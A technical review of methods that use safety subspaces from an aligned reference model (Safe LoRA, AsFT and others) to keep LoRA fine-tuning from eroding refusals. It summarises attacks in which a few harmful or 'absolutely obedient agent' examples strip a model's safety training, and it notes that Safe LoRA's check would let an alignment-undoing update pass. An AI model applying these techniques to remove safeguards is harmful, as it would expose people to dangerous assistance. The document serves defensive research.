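# Safety subspaces taken from an aligned reference model: how they constrain fine-tuning and what they depend on

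## Fine-tuning, safety loss and what a reference model supplies

Developers usually build a large language model in two stages. They first train a network on a very large corpus to predict the next piece of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. They then train the base model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. The result is an aligned model, whose name often ends in "chat" or "instruct". For many open models, both versions are public. For example, anyone can download Meta's Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-7b-chat and subtract one model's weights from the other's.

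People often train an aligned model a little further on their own data, such as medical questions or customer dialogues. This fine-tuning tends to weaken the model's refusals. Some methods for preventing this use the original aligned model as a reference. They compute a safety subspace from it, which is a set of directions in the weights or in the activations (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) that the methods' designers believe carry refusal behaviour. They then restrict the fine-tuning in relation to those directions. Whether this works depends on what the directions contain, and therefore on the reference model.

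### The update

A layer of the network multiplies an incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W₀. Fine-tuning changes the matrix to W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is the update. Full fine-tuning leaves every entry of ΔW free. Most work on safety subspaces concerns a cheaper procedure, low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes W₀ and writes the update as the product of two thin matrices:

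W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 wide. For a square matrix of that width, B and A together hold 49,152 numbers at rank two, compared with about 151 million in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model.

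LoRA suits the remedies because it keeps each layer's entire fine-tuning update in a separate matrix, BA. A method can measure, shrink or project this update before adding it to the aligned weights.

### How fine-tuning erodes refusals

The concern dates from October 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's commercial service) and Llama-2-7b-Chat, then tested each model on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully), and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

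Screening the training data for harmful content would not have prevented every attack. In a second attack, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained no toxic content but trained the models to present themselves as an "absolutely obedient agent". When test prompts addressed the models by that name, harmfulness rates reached 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2.

Fine-tuning on benign data did less damage, but still a substantial amount. One pass through Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in newer models. Of 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models on harmless data, 84 increased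 compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points, and 81 of those 84 used instruction-style data rather than narrow tasks such as school mathematics.

An obvious way to reduce the safety loss is to mix examples of refusal into the training data, which Qi and colleagues tried with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding 500 safe examples to Alpaca cut it from 31.8% to 19.7%. Both rates remained well above the rate before fine-tuning. Reference-based methods instead try to stop the update from disturbing the refusals that the aligned model already has.

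### Subspaces and projections in two dimensions

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to illustrate the linear algebra behind these methods. Suppose the aligned weights minus the base weights give a matrix V with rows (3, 0.4) and (4, −0.3). The column space of V, the set of all outputs V can produce, is the whole plane because the columns (3, 4) and (0.4, −0.3) are not parallel. But the first column has length 5 and the second only 0.5.

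Singular value decomposition (SVD) brings out such imbalances in any matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of pieces, each with an output direction u, an input direction v and a strength, the singular value. For this V:

V = 5·u₁v₁ᵀ + 0.5·u₂v₂ᵀ, with u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), v₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0.8, −0.6), v₂ = (0, 1)

The first piece accounts for 99% of V's squared size, so we can drop the second and use the line through u₁ as the subspace. The truncation matters because V's full column space is the entire plane, and projecting onto it would change nothing. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) build their candidate subspaces this way in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using the k strongest output directions.

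Projection onto the line means multiplication by P = u₁u₁ᵀ, which has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Now let fine-tuning produce a rank-one LoRA update, with B the column (2, 1) and A the row (1, −1). Three matrices result:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW = BA | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | 10 |
| PΔW, the part inside the subspace | (1.2, −1.2) | (1.6, −1.6) | 8 |
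| (I − P)ΔW, the part outside it | (0.8, −0.8) | (−0.6, 0.6) | 2 |

The null space of ΔW is the set of inputs that it sends to zero. The vector (1, 1) is one of them, so a prompt that reaches this layer as (1, 1) gets the same output before and after fine-tuning. If harmful prompts instead reach the layer as multiples of (1, 0), the update changes the layer's response to them, because ΔW sends (1, 0) to (2, 1). Multiplying ΔW on the right by the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) prevents this by erasing the first coordinate of any input. The resulting update has rows (0, −2) and (0, −1), so it has no effect on harmful prompts but still acts on the second coordinate. Multiplying on the right limits which inputs the update can respond to, whereas multiplying on the left, as P does, limits what it can output.

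### Two kinds of reference

Some methods subtract the base model's weights from the aligned reference model's, layer by layer, and treat the difference, V, as a record of what alignment changed. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses V to correct the fine-tuning update after training ends. This requires only the two checkpoints (saved sets of weights), with no prompts or extra training. The weakness is that V reflects everything the model learned between the two checkpoints, including how to hold a conversation and follow instructions as well as when to refuse. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also compute a purer version of V by training a base model only on safe responses and subtracting the base weights from the result.

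Other methods need only the aligned model and a set of safety prompts. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) and *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) run harmful prompts through the model and record its activations. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) records gradients, which measure how much a small change in each trainable weight would change the probability of the desired response. Its safety subspace consists of the directions of weight change that affect this probability most.

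Not needing the base version is an advantage, since developers do not always release it. Li and colleagues make this argument against weight-difference methods, which need it. The drawback is that the result depends on the prompts and on how the aligned model responds to them. If the model already complies with some of the harmful prompts, a method that freezes its activations will preserve that compliance as well as the refusals.

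The effect of fine-tuning also depends on where in the prompt the activations are read. Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each aligned model to tell harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the end of the chat template, the fixed text between the request and the answer, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation between the two classes, against 87% in the rest. This is evidence against simple forgetting, which Qi and colleagues had raised as a possible explanation. It also suggests that a method which preserves activations only within the request may be protecting something that fine-tuning does not destroy. However, the classifier only detects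 what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

### Confining the update or keeping it out

Some methods confine the update to the subspace by replacing ΔW with PΔW. Others keep the update out of the subspace, using (I − P)ΔW or a null-space condition like the one above. In the two-dimensional example, the first approach would keep exactly the component that the second removes.

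The argument for confining updates to V is that V leads from a model without safety training to one with it, so moving along V should be harmless, and the danger should lie in directions that alignment never touched. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer evidence for this in *AsFT*. The aligned models they perturbed tolerated large moves along V, but small moves at right angles to it, in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, quickly produced unsafe answers. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin with V as its long axis. Hsu and colleagues also assume that deviation from V is the root cause of the safety loss.

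Some methods keep the fine-tuning update out of the safety subspace, on the assumption that the model's safe behavior depends on it. Guo and colleagues remove the component of each training step that lies in the subspace, so the model learns the new task using other directions. The null-space variant comes close to guaranteeing that refusals are preserved. If the update maps a harmful prompt's activations to zero in every layer, the network processes that prompt as it did before fine-tuning, so a model that refused it before will still refuse it.

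The two positions mostly concern different subspaces, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Methods that confine updates to a subspace tend to derive it from the weight difference, while methods that keep updates out of a subspace tend to derive it from activations or gradients. Both approaches may therefore help, though each has a gap.

Projecting an update onto the column space of V does not restrict its sign. The update −V would turn the aligned model back into the base model, yet it lies entirely within that space, so a rule that confines updates to the space leaves it unchanged. Confinement therefore depends on the empirical assumption that fine-tuning does not move the weights backwards along V. Keeping updates out of a safety subspace, by contrast, protects only the directions that someone measured. Guo and colleagues expect some damage to reach the refusals indirectly, through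 representations that safety shares with other abilities, and they add a monitoring step to catch it. Keeping updates out also makes a new task harder to learn wherever it needs the protected directions.

Either operation also shrinks the update, and a smaller update changes the model less, so it usually does less harm too. In the example, confining the update to the subspace leaves 80% of its squared size, and keeping it out of the subspace leaves 20%. A drop in harmful answers after projection is therefore weak evidence that the subspace is related to safety. A better test compares the projected update with a scale-matched control, which shrinks the original update by the same amount but keeps its direction.

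### Measures of safety

Researchers repeatedly use three measures of safety. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share it answers, and researchers use the term even when nobody is attacking the model. A harmfulness score comes from a judge, usually another language model, that grades each answer.

Metrics with the same name can measure different things. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of harmful prompts whose responses a judge model labels unsafe. Hsu and colleagues use the same name for a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. An average score and a rate can also give different impressions of the same model. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 in the 2023 study averaged 1.79 out of 5, which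 looks mild, but 16.1% of its answers got the worst possible grade.

Qi and colleagues ran five tools over the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after one pass through Alpaca:

| Tool | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 11.2% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4 judge (score of 5) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 1.8% |
| Detoxify | 0% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0% | 0.3% |

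The last three tools look mainly for toxic or explicit language, so they can miss politely worded instructions for fraud. Keyword matching can wrongly flag safe responses. When asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, one model wrote an article saying there was no such link. The keyword count flagged the article because it contained no apology, while GPT-4 gave it the safest grade.

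Judge models can also mislabel replies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. The measured harmfulness of the version most accurate on the task was 48.7%, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning, and much of that reflected lost coherence. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, harmfulness as measured by Llama Guard fell over training, while compliance as measured by a different evaluator rose.

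A high refusal rate can also be a fault, because the model may be refusing harmless requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts such refusals as lost alignment, along with the acceptance of harmful requests, but a measure built only on harmful prompts misses them. Even the choice of harmful prompts can reverse the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics and used the same classifier to judge it on two benchmarks. The fine-tuned model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a benchmark drawn from the BeaverTails collection.

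## Safe LoRA: projecting updates onto the difference between two checkpoints

Safe LoRA is the simplest method that confines a fine-tuning update to V, the aligned weights minus the base weights. A developer fine-tunes the aligned model with ordinary LoRA, then runs a short script that edits the finished update one layer at a time. Hsu and colleagues keep the V matrices on disk and load them onto the GPU one by one, so memory is not much of a problem.

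### The procedure

In the main experiments, LoRA alters two weight matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks. These are the query and value matrices of attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on the tokens before it. That makes 64 updates, and the paper counts each as a layer. The script handles each one as follows:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get V.
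2. Build a square matrix from V that acts on the layer's outputs. The exact version is Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the textbook formula for projection onto the column space of V. The faster version is C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where the Frobenius norm ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the update ΔW by this matrix and compute the cosine between the original and the result, treating each as one long list of numbers. A cosine of 1 means that the multiplication did not change the update's direction.
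4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with the multiplied version. Otherwise keep ΔW as trained.

A user can also replace the updates in a fixed number of layers, choosing the layers with the lowest cosines. Either way, most layers usually keep their original update, because replacing all of the updates would lower performance on the new task too much.

Hsu and colleagues justify the method geometrically. They assume that V defines a safety-related part of weight space, while LoRA searches low-rank updates for a solution to the new task. Projecting that solution should then give an update that belongs to both sets. This interpretation is not a theorem, and the algebra of the two operators does not fit it well.

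### The exact projector leaves square layers unchanged

The exact formula contains the inverse of VᵀV, which exists only if the columns of V are linearly independent. When V is square, independent columns make V itself invertible, and the formula collapses:

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V·V⁻¹·(Vᵀ)⁻¹·Vᵀ = I

When V is invertible, its column space is the whole output space, so every update already lies in it and projecting amounts to multiplying by the identity matrix I. The cosine is therefore 1 in every such layer, and even if the script replaces the update with its projection, the update stays the same. The two-dimensional example above avoided this by dropping V's weaker direction before projecting, but Safe LoRA's formula has no such step.

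For a square layer, the formula either leaves the update unchanged or is undefined. The query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B are all square, 4,096 by 4,096. Llama-3-8B's value matrices have 1,024 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so their columns cannot be linearly independent and the inverse in the formula never exists. Substituting a pseudo-inverse, the standard workaround, would normally leave the update unchanged too.

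Hsu and colleagues nonetheless report a large effect for the exact version. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and applied both operators. They used GPT-4 to grade harmfulness on Qi and colleagues' 1-to-5 scale and general quality from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat after 100 harmful examples | Harmfulness | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
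| No correction | 4.66 | 4.54 |
| Exact projector | 1.18 | 5.96 |
| Faster operator | 1.055 | 6.34 |

If the exact projector were the identity, its row would match the uncorrected one. The two rows differ, and neither the paper nor its appendix explains why. Hsu and colleagues' pseudo-code uses only the faster operator.

The result remains unexplained, but one guess is numerical error. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio between V's largest and smallest singular values, so a ratio of 10,000 becomes 100 million, which is more than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. The computed inverse could then be badly wrong. Another guess is that the software discarded V's weakest directions or added a small constant to stabilize the inversion. Either step would turn the identity into a matrix that shrinks updates.

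### The faster operator rescales the update

Hsu and colleagues introduce C to save time. On an H100 graphics processor, it takes 0.0086 seconds per layer to build, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact projector. Over 64 layers, that is about half a second against a little over two minutes, so speed alone is a weak reason to prefer C. They call C an approximation of the exact projector, but it behaves quite differently.

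A true projection multiplies each direction by either 1 or 0, so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. C instead multiplies V's i-th output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖_F, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value. These factors can be any non-negative number, and they scale with V. Dividing every entry of V by ten also divides C by ten, although V's column space doesn't change.

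The two diagonal matrices V below illustrate this. The second is the first divided by ten. The update is the same as in the earlier example, where B is the column (2, 1) and A is the row (1, −1).

| | V = diag(2, 1) | V = diag(0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact projector | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) |
| ‖V‖_F | 2.236 | 0.2236 |
| Faster operator C | diag(1.789, 0.447) | diag(0.179, 0.045) |
| Cosine between ΔW and CΔW | 0.943 | 0.943 |
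| Length of CΔW relative to ΔW | 1.61 | 0.16 |

The "projected" update is 61% longer than the original with the larger V and 84% shorter with the smaller V. The exact projector leaves the update unchanged in both cases.

Real models are much closer to the second column. For a square layer with d outputs, the average of C's factors is ‖V‖_F/d, which is also the root-mean-square size of V's entries. Weights in models of this kind are typically a few hundredths or less, and alignment usually changes them by less than that. The average factor is therefore at most a few hundredths, and no factor can exceed V's largest singular value. Multiplying by C preserves an update only to the extent that the update lies along a few output directions in which alignment changed the layer strongly. For most updates, replacing ΔW with CΔW should come fairly close to deleting the update.

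### What the cosine test detects

When P is a true projection, the cosine in step 3 equals the length of PΔW divided by the length of ΔW, so a low cosine means that most of the update lies outside the subspace. In the earlier example, projection kept 80% of the squared size, so the cosine is √0.8, or about 0.89.

With C, the cosine measures only how far the multiplication turns the update. In the earlier example, V = diag(2, 1), alignment changed the layer least along the second coordinate. If an update's outputs all lie along that coordinate, C shrinks the update by more than half but does not turn it, so its cosine is exactly 1 and it passes any threshold. Updates fail when they mix strong and weak directions of V in certain proportions. The cosine is therefore at most loosely related to deviation from V, which Hsu and colleagues take to be the root cause of the safety loss.

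Like projection, the test ignores sign. For V = diag(2, 1), the update −V, which undoes alignment, has a cosine of 0.943, well above the thresholds people use. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method might find a way around it, but they do not try this or any other attack.

The cosine does not depend on the size of V, so two layers with the same score can receive corrections of very different strength, as in the table. The threshold controls how many layers the script edits, but the strength of each edit depends on how much alignment changed that layer.

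### Training on purely harmful data

The main experiment uses the 100 harmful examples. Hsu and colleagues replaced the update in every layer, so the cosine test had no effect. They measured attack success with the cruder method, which is based on refusal phrases.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.058 | 3.03% | 6.31 |
| After LoRA | 4.66 | 95.76% | 4.54 |
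| After LoRA and correction | 1.055 | 3.03% | 6.34 |

The correction returned all three measures to their starting values, as deleting the update would. The harmful training had lowered the MT-Bench score by almost two points, so undoing that training would be enough to raise it again.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct provides a better test because fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised its MT-Bench score, from 5.18 to 5.85. It also raised harmfulness from 1.097 to 4.637. The correction lowered harmfulness to 1.10, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.05. Losing the improvement along with the damage is evidence against the idea that the correction separates safety from usefulness. On Llama-2, the correction had the same effects after full fine-tuning as after LoRA. With full fine-tuning, it lowered harmfulness from 4.71 to 1.05 and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.325 to 6.401.

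A later experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct supports this reading. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) applied the faster operator to models that they had fine-tuned on several harmless tasks in turn. Before this fine-tuning, the model complied with 52.1% of harmful requests, and one sequence of tasks raised the figure to 76.2%. Thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 left it between 72.9% and 77.5%, while a threshold of 1.0, which replaced every update, lowered it to 50.4%. The full correction therefore restored the untuned model's behavior, including its compliance with about half of the harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure whether the model could still do the tasks.

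On Llama-3-8B, Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.5 reduced the fine-tuned model's compliance with harmful requests from 38.3% to 20.3%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous from 11.1% to 43.7%. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 5.8% of the harmful requests and refused 72.4% of the harmless ones, so Safe LoRA moved both rates part of the way back to their original values.

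Someone who knows that a dataset is wholly harmful can discard the update and keep the original model. The method is therefore useful only if it can remove the harm while keeping some of what the user wanted.

### Harmful examples hidden in a useful dataset

The dialogue-summary experiment tests this directly. Hsu and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 summarized conversations. Llama-2 was poor at this task before fine-tuning, so it had room to improve. Utility here is the Rouge-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. With the threshold at 0.35, the script replaced 7 of the 64 updates.

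| Training data | Method | Rouge-1 | Harmfulness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 34% | 1.058 | 3.03% |
| Dialogues only | LoRA | 49.57% | 1.27 | 9.70% |
| Dialogues only | Safe LoRA | 50.96% | 1.061 | 3.94% |
| Dialogues and harmful examples | LoRA | 50.66% | 2.63 | 45.45% |
| Dialogues and harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 49.79% | 1.297 | 8.79% |

The best evidence in the paper is that the corrected model kept nearly all of its new skill at summarizing while losing most of its harmfulness, which left it about as safe as a model trained on the dialogues alone. Deleting the whole update could not have produced this result, because the Rouge-1 score would have dropped back to 34%.

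The reason it worked is less clear. Perhaps the updates to those seven layers caused most of the damage and C removed the unsafe part of each. Or perhaps C nearly erased the seven updates, and the other 57 were enough for summarizing. The second explanation doesn't require V to be related to safety, except in choosing the layers. Hsu and colleagues did not compare their correction with erasing the same seven updates, correcting seven randomly chosen layers, or a scale-matched control, any of which would have helped distinguish the explanations.

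The number of layers to correct is another difficulty. In the appendix, Hsu and colleagues raised the harmful share of the data and corrected more layers each time:

| Harmful share | Layers corrected | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Rouge-1 before | Rouge-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 1.533 | 1.301 | 46.19% | 49.67% |
| 30% | 18 | 3.460 | 1.233 | 50.19% | 48.92% |
| 50% | 34 | 3.915 | 1.312 | 48.24% | 49.71% |

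The results are good at every level, and it is impressive that the model could still summarize with more than half of its updates corrected. But the developers knew how much harmful data they had put in, and a company that accepts customers' datasets usually doesn't. Such a company might instead use an index that Hsu and colleagues computed from the distance between the original and corrected updates. For Llama-2, the index was 0.80 after fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca dataset, 0.73 after the contaminated dialogues and 0.45 after purely harmful data. However, a higher learning rate could also lower the index, because the distance depends on the length of an update as well as its direction.

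The 10% row seems to repeat the setup of the main experiment, also with seven corrected layers, yet harmfulness before correction is 1.533 in this row and 2.63 in the main experiment. The corrected scores are nearly identical (1.301 and 1.297), so the size of the improvement depends mostly on which uncorrected run is the baseline. The tables contain no error bars, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the uncorrected runs is noise.

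The benefit also varied between models. On Llama-3, attack success on the contaminated task fell from 20.61% to 10.30%, and the Rouge-1 score barely changed. On Google's Gemma, attack success fell from 93.33% to 32.42%, and the Rouge-1 score dropped from 49.95% to 46.49%. That is a large improvement, but most developers would not release a model that fails to refuse a third of harmful requests.

### Training on Alpaca

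Hsu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on about 50,000 Alpaca records with no harmful examples added. The attack success rate was 86.67% after this fine-tuning, and Safe LoRA reduced it to 6.67%.

The first of these numbers overstates how harmful the uncorrected model was. The model's average harmfulness score was only 2.25 out of 5. Since the lowest possible score is 1, at most 31% of its answers can have received a 5, and the true share was probably lower. Most of the "successful attacks" must therefore have been answers that contained no refusal phrase but weren't fully harmful. The correction lowered the average score from 2.25 to 1.09, which is still a substantial improvement.

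Safe LoRA also raised the MT-Bench score from 5.06 to 5.62. The untuned model had scored 6.31, so fine-tuning had again lowered utility by the study's own measure, and partly undoing it would look like an improvement in both safety and utility. The paper's comparison of the two operators reports 6.35 for the faster one on Alpaca, which is close to the untuned model's score. Hsu and colleagues do not explain why this differs from 5.62.

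Hsu and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with two methods that add training data. One mixes in examples of safe answers. The other trains the model to refuse when a secret phrase is present, and the developer then adds that phrase to every prompt. On Alpaca, both did badly, with attack success rates of 80% and 83.33%, but each had only ten extra examples among 50,000. Hsu and colleagues had set that number at a tenth of the purely harmful dataset and used it in every experiment. On the contaminated dialogues, where ten examples made up a larger share, mixing in safe answers gave a harmfulness score of 1.32, almost the same as Safe LoRA's 1.297.

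### The 2026 re-test

In a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council object that researchers in this field tend to choose training settings arbitrarily. A safety method may look good because the fine-tuning it corrects was too short or too aggressive to be useful. In practice, people try several settings and keep the model that does best on their task, so the team tested Safe LoRA on models chosen that way.

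They fine-tuned two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen-3 models (4 and 8 billion) on tasks with checkable answers: school mathematics, advanced science questions with written reasoning, school science questions with one-letter answers, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each model and task, they tried four LoRA configurations and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They adapted Safe LoRA from its official code.

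The table below covers mathematics and advanced science, where the models had to write out their reasoning. Each cell gives task accuracy, then harmfulness, both in percent. Harmfulness is the share of answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts that Llama Guard marked as unsafe. The LoRA column shows the most accurate checkpoint, while Safe LoRA has results for both the most accurate checkpoint and the safest.

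| Task and model | Untuned | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 1B | 9.7 / 9.4 | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 31.1 / 5.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama 8B | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 4B | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 8B | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
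| Science, Llama 1B | 26.1 / 9.4 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
| Science, Llama 8B | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Science, Qwen 4B | 29.5 / 27.0 | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 76.8 / 8.3 |
| Science, Qwen 8B | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

Safe LoRA usually reduced accuracy on the Llama models. The smaller model lost 8 points on advanced science even at its most accurate checkpoint. The safest version of the larger model lost more than four-fifths of its gain in mathematics, but the most accurate version kept nearly all of that gain and was still safer than ordinary LoRA.

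Both Qwen models were better at mathematics and safer with Safe LoRA than without it. The study does not establish why. Plausibly, the models could already do much of the mathematics and mainly had to learn the expected answer format. A weaker update might teach the format while doing less damage to the existing skill. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that differences in format may have led them to underestimate accuracy in some cases.

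Qwen 8B on advanced science is the only setting in the study where even the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint was more harmful than ordinary LoRA. The difference was under one percentage point, about 16 of 1,840 answers, and could be chance. The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint gave unsafe answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for ordinary LoRA, a difference of about 74 answers. It was also slightly less accurate than ordinary LoRA.

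The "safest" column somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because it gives the lowest harmfulness among many checkpoints, while the LoRA column gives the harmfulness of a checkpoint chosen for accuracy. Comparing the most accurate checkpoint from each method is fairer. In that comparison, Safe LoRA had lower harmfulness than LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task and higher harmfulness in 5, though the difference was negligible in two of the 16. The five include Llama 8B on both advanced science and the yes-or-no questions. So a developer can't assume that Safe LoRA will reduce harmfulness for a given model and task.

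These results don't refute the original results on harmful data, since the re-test used only harmless datasets. There was also less damage to repair. Harmfulness tended to rise during the first one or two passes through the data and fall later, and by the final pass both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe on average as before fine-tuning. A study that stops after one pass may therefore report a safety loss that a user who trains to the best accuracy would never see. Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not say what causes the recovery.

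### Incoherent answers and unreliable judges

Safe LoRA's largest apparent improvement in the re-test was for Qwen 4B trained on the one-letter science questions, where measured harmfulness fell from 48.7% to 4.5% and accuracy fell by only 2 points. This is probably also the least trustworthy improvement, because Llama Guard so often marked that model's useless single-letter replies as unsafe.

The same thing happened with Llama. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked a version trained on the yes-or-no questions how to destroy the evidence of a killing, it answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the answer as unsafe, presumably because it had seen few such exchanges in training. The models corrected with Safe LoRA went back to answering in sentences. This is a gain in coherence, but it appears in the harmfulness rate as a gain in safety. Counting refusal phrases, as Hsu and colleagues did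 to measure attack success, would also misclassify one-word or one-letter replies, since they contain no such phrases.

To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when another language model, in this case GPT-2, predicts a text poorly. Qwen 4B checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness rates. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score.

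Discarding the incoherent replies would still not show whether the model is safe. A model that has learned to answer only with a letter may pick the harmful option when a user phrases a dangerous request as a multiple-choice question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, so that the test resembles how people will use the model.

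## AsFT, SafeMERGE and CSULoRA: gentler uses of the same difference

When Safe LoRA corrects a layer, it probably removes nearly all of that layer's update, and the other layers have to work without it. Several later methods also use V to represent what alignment changed, but they try to weaken or offset the unsafe part of an update while keeping the rest.

### AsFT: a penalty during training

AsFT acts during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. Yang and colleagues argue that correcting some layers and not others disrupts features that the layers learned together. A constraint that applies from the first training step lets the layers adapt to it jointly. The loss is

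L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the user's data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If C were a true projection onto V's column space, training could move freely within that space and would pay a price for leaving it.

The penalty's effect depends on the choice of C. If C were the exact projector, it would be the identity for any invertible square layer, and the penalty would always be zero. To save time, Yang and colleagues use Safe LoRA's faster operator, VVᵀ/‖V‖_F. In real models, the factors by which this operator multiplies different directions average at most a few hundredths, so I − C is close to I and the penalty is close to λ‖ΔW‖². In a direction that C multiplies by 0.03, for example, the penalty is 0.97², or 94%, of what it would be without C. AsFT should therefore behave much like fine-tuning with an ordinary penalty on the size of the update.

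One of the paper's experiments seems to rule this out, but the test was probably too weak. Yang and colleagues reversed the penalty so that it applied to movement along V, and harmful answers stayed frequent at every λ. If they used the same operator, the reversed penalty along V would be 0.03², less than a thousandth of the ordinary one, and would have had almost no effect whatever V represents. Removing C from the loss would be a better test.

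The closest comparison in the paper is with Lisa, a method that limits how far the weights drift and also trains on safety data. In the default setting, 16.8% of answers were harmful with Lisa, compared with 4.0% with AsFT. This is some evidence in AsFT's favor, but the two training procedures differ in too many ways for it to be conclusive.

### How far the weights can move before safety drops

The case for the penalty is based on the "narrow safety basin". Yang and colleagues moved the weights of three aligned models within a plane, with V as one axis. To get the other axis, they fine-tuned the aligned model on 1,000 harmful examples, subtracted the aligned weights and made the result perpendicular to V. They scaled both directions to the size of each layer's weights, so a step of 0.1 changes a layer by a tenth of its size. They tested each altered model on 80 prompts from AdvBench, a standard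 set of harmful instructions, and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe.

| Model | Longest safe step along V | Longest safe step along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

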